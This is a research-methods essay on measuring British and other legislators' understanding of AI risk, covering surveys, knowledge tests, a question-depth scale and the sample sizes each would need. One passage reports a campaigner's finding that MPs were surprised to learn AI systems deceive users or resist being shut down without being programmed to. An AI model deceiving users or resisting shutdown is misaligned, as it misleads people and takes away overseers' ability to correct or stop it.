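The early 2026 survey comes from *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) by Teneo, a communications consultancy that advises companies on winning arguments about AI. MPs chose the argument they thought would most persuade other MPs, so the answers reflect opinion in Westminster. Fraud and abuse came first with 31 per cent, followed by unpredictable harms with 29 per cent and the loss of middle-income jobs with 17 per cent. A researcher could check whether written questions about AI risk follow the same order. A match would support the coding of the questions' subjects but not of their depth.

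Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Democrats wanted federal regulation, compared with 28 per cent of Republicans. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case one Democrat changing their answer would move the Democratic figure by about seven points.

Two other American surveys have similar limits. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Officials reported whether they would feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, which again measures confidence. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57 per cent of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, but an aide can hold that view without knowing much about AI.

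### Testing knowledge directly

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested the public's knowledge of AI with three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes. It counted people who got all three right as having high knowledge. Most MPs would probably get all three right, so their scores would have no room to rise.

Harder test questions could be based on what members have got wrong. The ControlAI campaigner found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down without any engineer having programmed them to. The campaigner didn't count how many were surprised, but a question about the cause of such behaviour would probably distinguish members who understand AI from those who don't better than a question about the name of a company.

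Researchers could then check whether members with high test scores also ask deeper questions. Errors in both measures would hide part of the relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the depth score × reliability of the test)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.49. About 30 MPs would be enough to detect that. If the observed correlation were 0.3, the study would need about 85 MPs, all of whom had asked about AI. Pollsters usually reach 16 per cent of MPs, so getting 85 replies would require about 530 MPs who had asked about AI. Only 524 MPs asked a written question on any subject in the second half of 2025. One House of Commons is therefore too small to detect a weak relationship this way.

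A better response rate would help. *Abgeordnetenbefragung Ergebnisbericht* (2025) describes a survey on another subject, for which researchers wrote by post to all 2,612 members of Germany's state and federal parliaments and sent two email reminders. They got 532 replies, or 20.4 per cent, ten times the rate of the American email survey, though 40 of those members gave up during the opening questions.

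### Interviews, expert ratings and government documents

Interviews need fewer people. A researcher could choose 30 AI questions, half from levels 2 and 3 and half from levels 4 and 5, and interview the members who submitted them about who wrote each question, why it mattered and what a bad answer would have looked like. If members with level 5 questions explained them no better than the others explained theirs, the scale would be measuring the skill of whoever drafted the question.

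Interviews may also reveal learning that the scale misses. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment with US state legislators in which stories about AI's effects were as persuasive as expert information. A member who learned about AI fraud from a constituent's experience might ask a question that cites no evidence or mechanism, which would place it at level 3.

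Expert ratings are useful only if the experts don't use the codebook. Three specialists might read 200 exchanges from hearings, with names and dates removed, and judge how well each member understood the subject. If the specialists disagree, the exchanges probably contain too little evidence of understanding for any scale to measure it.

The best comparison for the executive is with government documents of the same date. A researcher could list what the government had published, including risk assessments, on each of 20 AI subjects, and check whether the subjects with the most detailed documents also drew the most detailed answers. The reply to John Slinger about chatbots and elections would fail this test, since the AI Security Institute had already published research on the subject. National AI strategies are a weaker comparison. Stanford HAI warns that its map of them shows "policy intent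 rather than actual progress".

Other studies of the same texts can also provide a check. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the narratives about AI in the European Parliament's documents changed little from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT's release, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the German research centre CAIS. If the depth scale rose steeply over the same years, members might have been adding detail to the same narratives, and a researcher would have to read the documents to find out.

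### Why laws and budgets are weak evidence

If deeper questions reflect better understanding, they should come before more specific bills, larger budgets for AI oversight and more expert staff. Researchers can test this by checking whether the depth of questions in one half-year predicts these outcomes in the next, controlling for earlier outcomes. The order matters because a bill also prompts detailed questions.

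Even if question records correctly predict what lawmakers do, something else may have influenced both. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment on emergency powers over data centres and AI models, drafted with ControlAI's help. He also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. If ControlAI's briefings had also led to deeper questions, those questions would predict the bill because ControlAI had influenced both.

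Counting bills does not solve this problem. American state legislators introduced 1,346 bills on AI in a single year, but Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that politicians and their staff know far less about AI than they need to. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said congressional aides had come to him with no direction except that their boss wanted to "do something on AI".

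A law's specificity can also be a misleading sign of how well legislators understand AI. In 2019 Illinois passed America's first law on AI in hiring, but Jacobson and colleagues report that the bill left its House committee without debate or witnesses. In Idaho the same year, the sponsor of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial dropped a requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias, and the bill then passed unanimously. This compromise made the final law less demanding, and Jacobson and colleagues suggest that legislators can use vagueness deliberately to win votes from both parties.

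Budgets have a similar weakness, because a department can buy a lot of AI without understanding its risks. Stanford HAI puts British public contracts for AI at about $1.6 billion between 2013 and 2024, with 28 per cent of that in 2024. Spending on people who test or regulate AI would be a better measure.

*Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) is the widest record of what legislatures have done on AI. It is kept by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, and covered 68 countries by 25 May 2026. It counts legislation, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions, using information from the parliaments themselves. Brazil is listed for more than 40 bills, a special committee and a series of public hearings, and Algeria for a seminar on AI and cybercrime, an amended cybercrime law and a draft bill that had yet to reach parliament.

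A researcher who used the list as a score would run into several problems:

- The EU's AI Act reduces the need for national laws, as the union points out, so a country such as Austria may look less active than a country outside the EU that has to write its own rules.
- Some actions never become law. The Canadian entry describes committee work on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as continuing, although the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The upper house in Bahrain approved an AI law unanimously in April 2024, and the lower house was still reviewing it two years later.
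- Longer entries are not always fuller ones. Argentina's describes the same resolution twice, and Brazil's repeats the creation of its special committee.
- A parliament that reports nothing to the union may look inactive when it isn't.

The record is more useful for finding committees to study. For example, the Australian Senate set up a committee on adopting AI in March 2024. It held six public hearings and reported that November, so a researcher could compare its members with other senators before and after the inquiry.

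### Trying the scale on climate change and pandemics

Before using the scale to look for changes in understanding of AI, researchers should check that it can detect a change they already know about. For example, they could apply it to questions about climate change from 2003 to 2012, with new examples in the codebook but the same definitions of the levels. During that period, Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005, 412 MPs signed a motion supporting it, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

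The share of questions at level 5 should rise after 2008, because the Climate Change Act set legal limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, that members could test policies against. If the scale did not detect that rise, it would be unlikely to detect a subtler one in questions about AI. But a rise would not prove that members understood the climate better, because a new law also gives them more to cite, as new AI rules would.

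Pandemics are a better test because knowledge of them should have outlasted attention. Almost every MP learned something about transmission, testing and vaccines in 2020 and 2021, and public interest later fell. Scores on the scale and on the separate code for accuracy should both rise between 2019 and 2021. Among MPs who served throughout, the depth of questions about pandemics should still be well above its 2019 level in 2023, even if they asked far fewer. If depth fell back along with the number of questions, the scale would be tracking attention rather than knowledge.

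### A minimal study

The design below tests the claim that British MPs came to understand AI risk better between 2027 and 2028. No earlier survey tested MPs' knowledge, so nobody can measure how much they learned between 2023 and 2026. Ending in 2028 reduces the risk that an election, due by August 2029, will replace many members during the study.

1. Write down the claim, the harms it covers, the codebook and the result that would refute it, and publish them before collecting data.
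2. Apply the scale to pandemic questions from 2019, 2021 and 2023, and stop if it fails the test above.
3. Code AI questions from January to June in both years, along with questions on other technical subjects. Detecting a rise in deep questions from 12 to 18 per cent takes about 550 AI questions from each year. Showing that the rise is specific to AI takes about 1,000 AI questions and 1,000 others from each year, or 4,000 in all. If there are only 200 AI questions in each period, the study can reliably detect only a rise from 12 to about 23 per cent.
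4. Give about 100 MPs a ten-question test of knowledge in early 2027 and test the same people again in late 2028. Polling companies can reach that many. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) covered 100 MPs in just over a month and weighted the results by party, region, age, length of service and marginality. Two versions of the test, with half the MPs taking each one first, would prevent anyone from improving just by remembering the answers.
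5. Interview 30 members about their own questions, as described above.
6. Compare about 40 members who served on AI inquiries with 40 similar members who did not.

For the fourth step, at least 64 MPs need to take both tests. If individual changes in score typically vary by two questions out of ten, testing 64 MPs gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gain of 0.7 questions.

The researchers also have to decide in advance how large a gain matters. Suppose they choose one more correct answer out of ten, and the 64 MPs improve by an average of 0.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7. The whole interval is below one, so the result refutes the claim that MPs' understanding rose by an amount that matters, at least for the kind of MP who agrees to take a test. This holds even if the share of deep parliamentary questions rose from 12 to 18 per cent.

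| Knowledge test | Depth of AI questions, compared with other subjects | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by at least one question | Rises more | MPs learned, and the record picked it up |
| Rises by at least one question | No difference | MPs learned, and the record missed it |
| Gain clearly below one question | Rises more | The claim is wrong; look for better briefings, new staff or a campaign |
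| Gain clearly below one question | No difference | The claim is wrong |

If the confidence interval includes one, the test was too small to settle the matter.

Researchers who cannot persuade MPs to take a test can still carry out the first three steps, but they can then claim only that questions about AI became deeper. That claim fails if questions on other technical subjects deepened as much.
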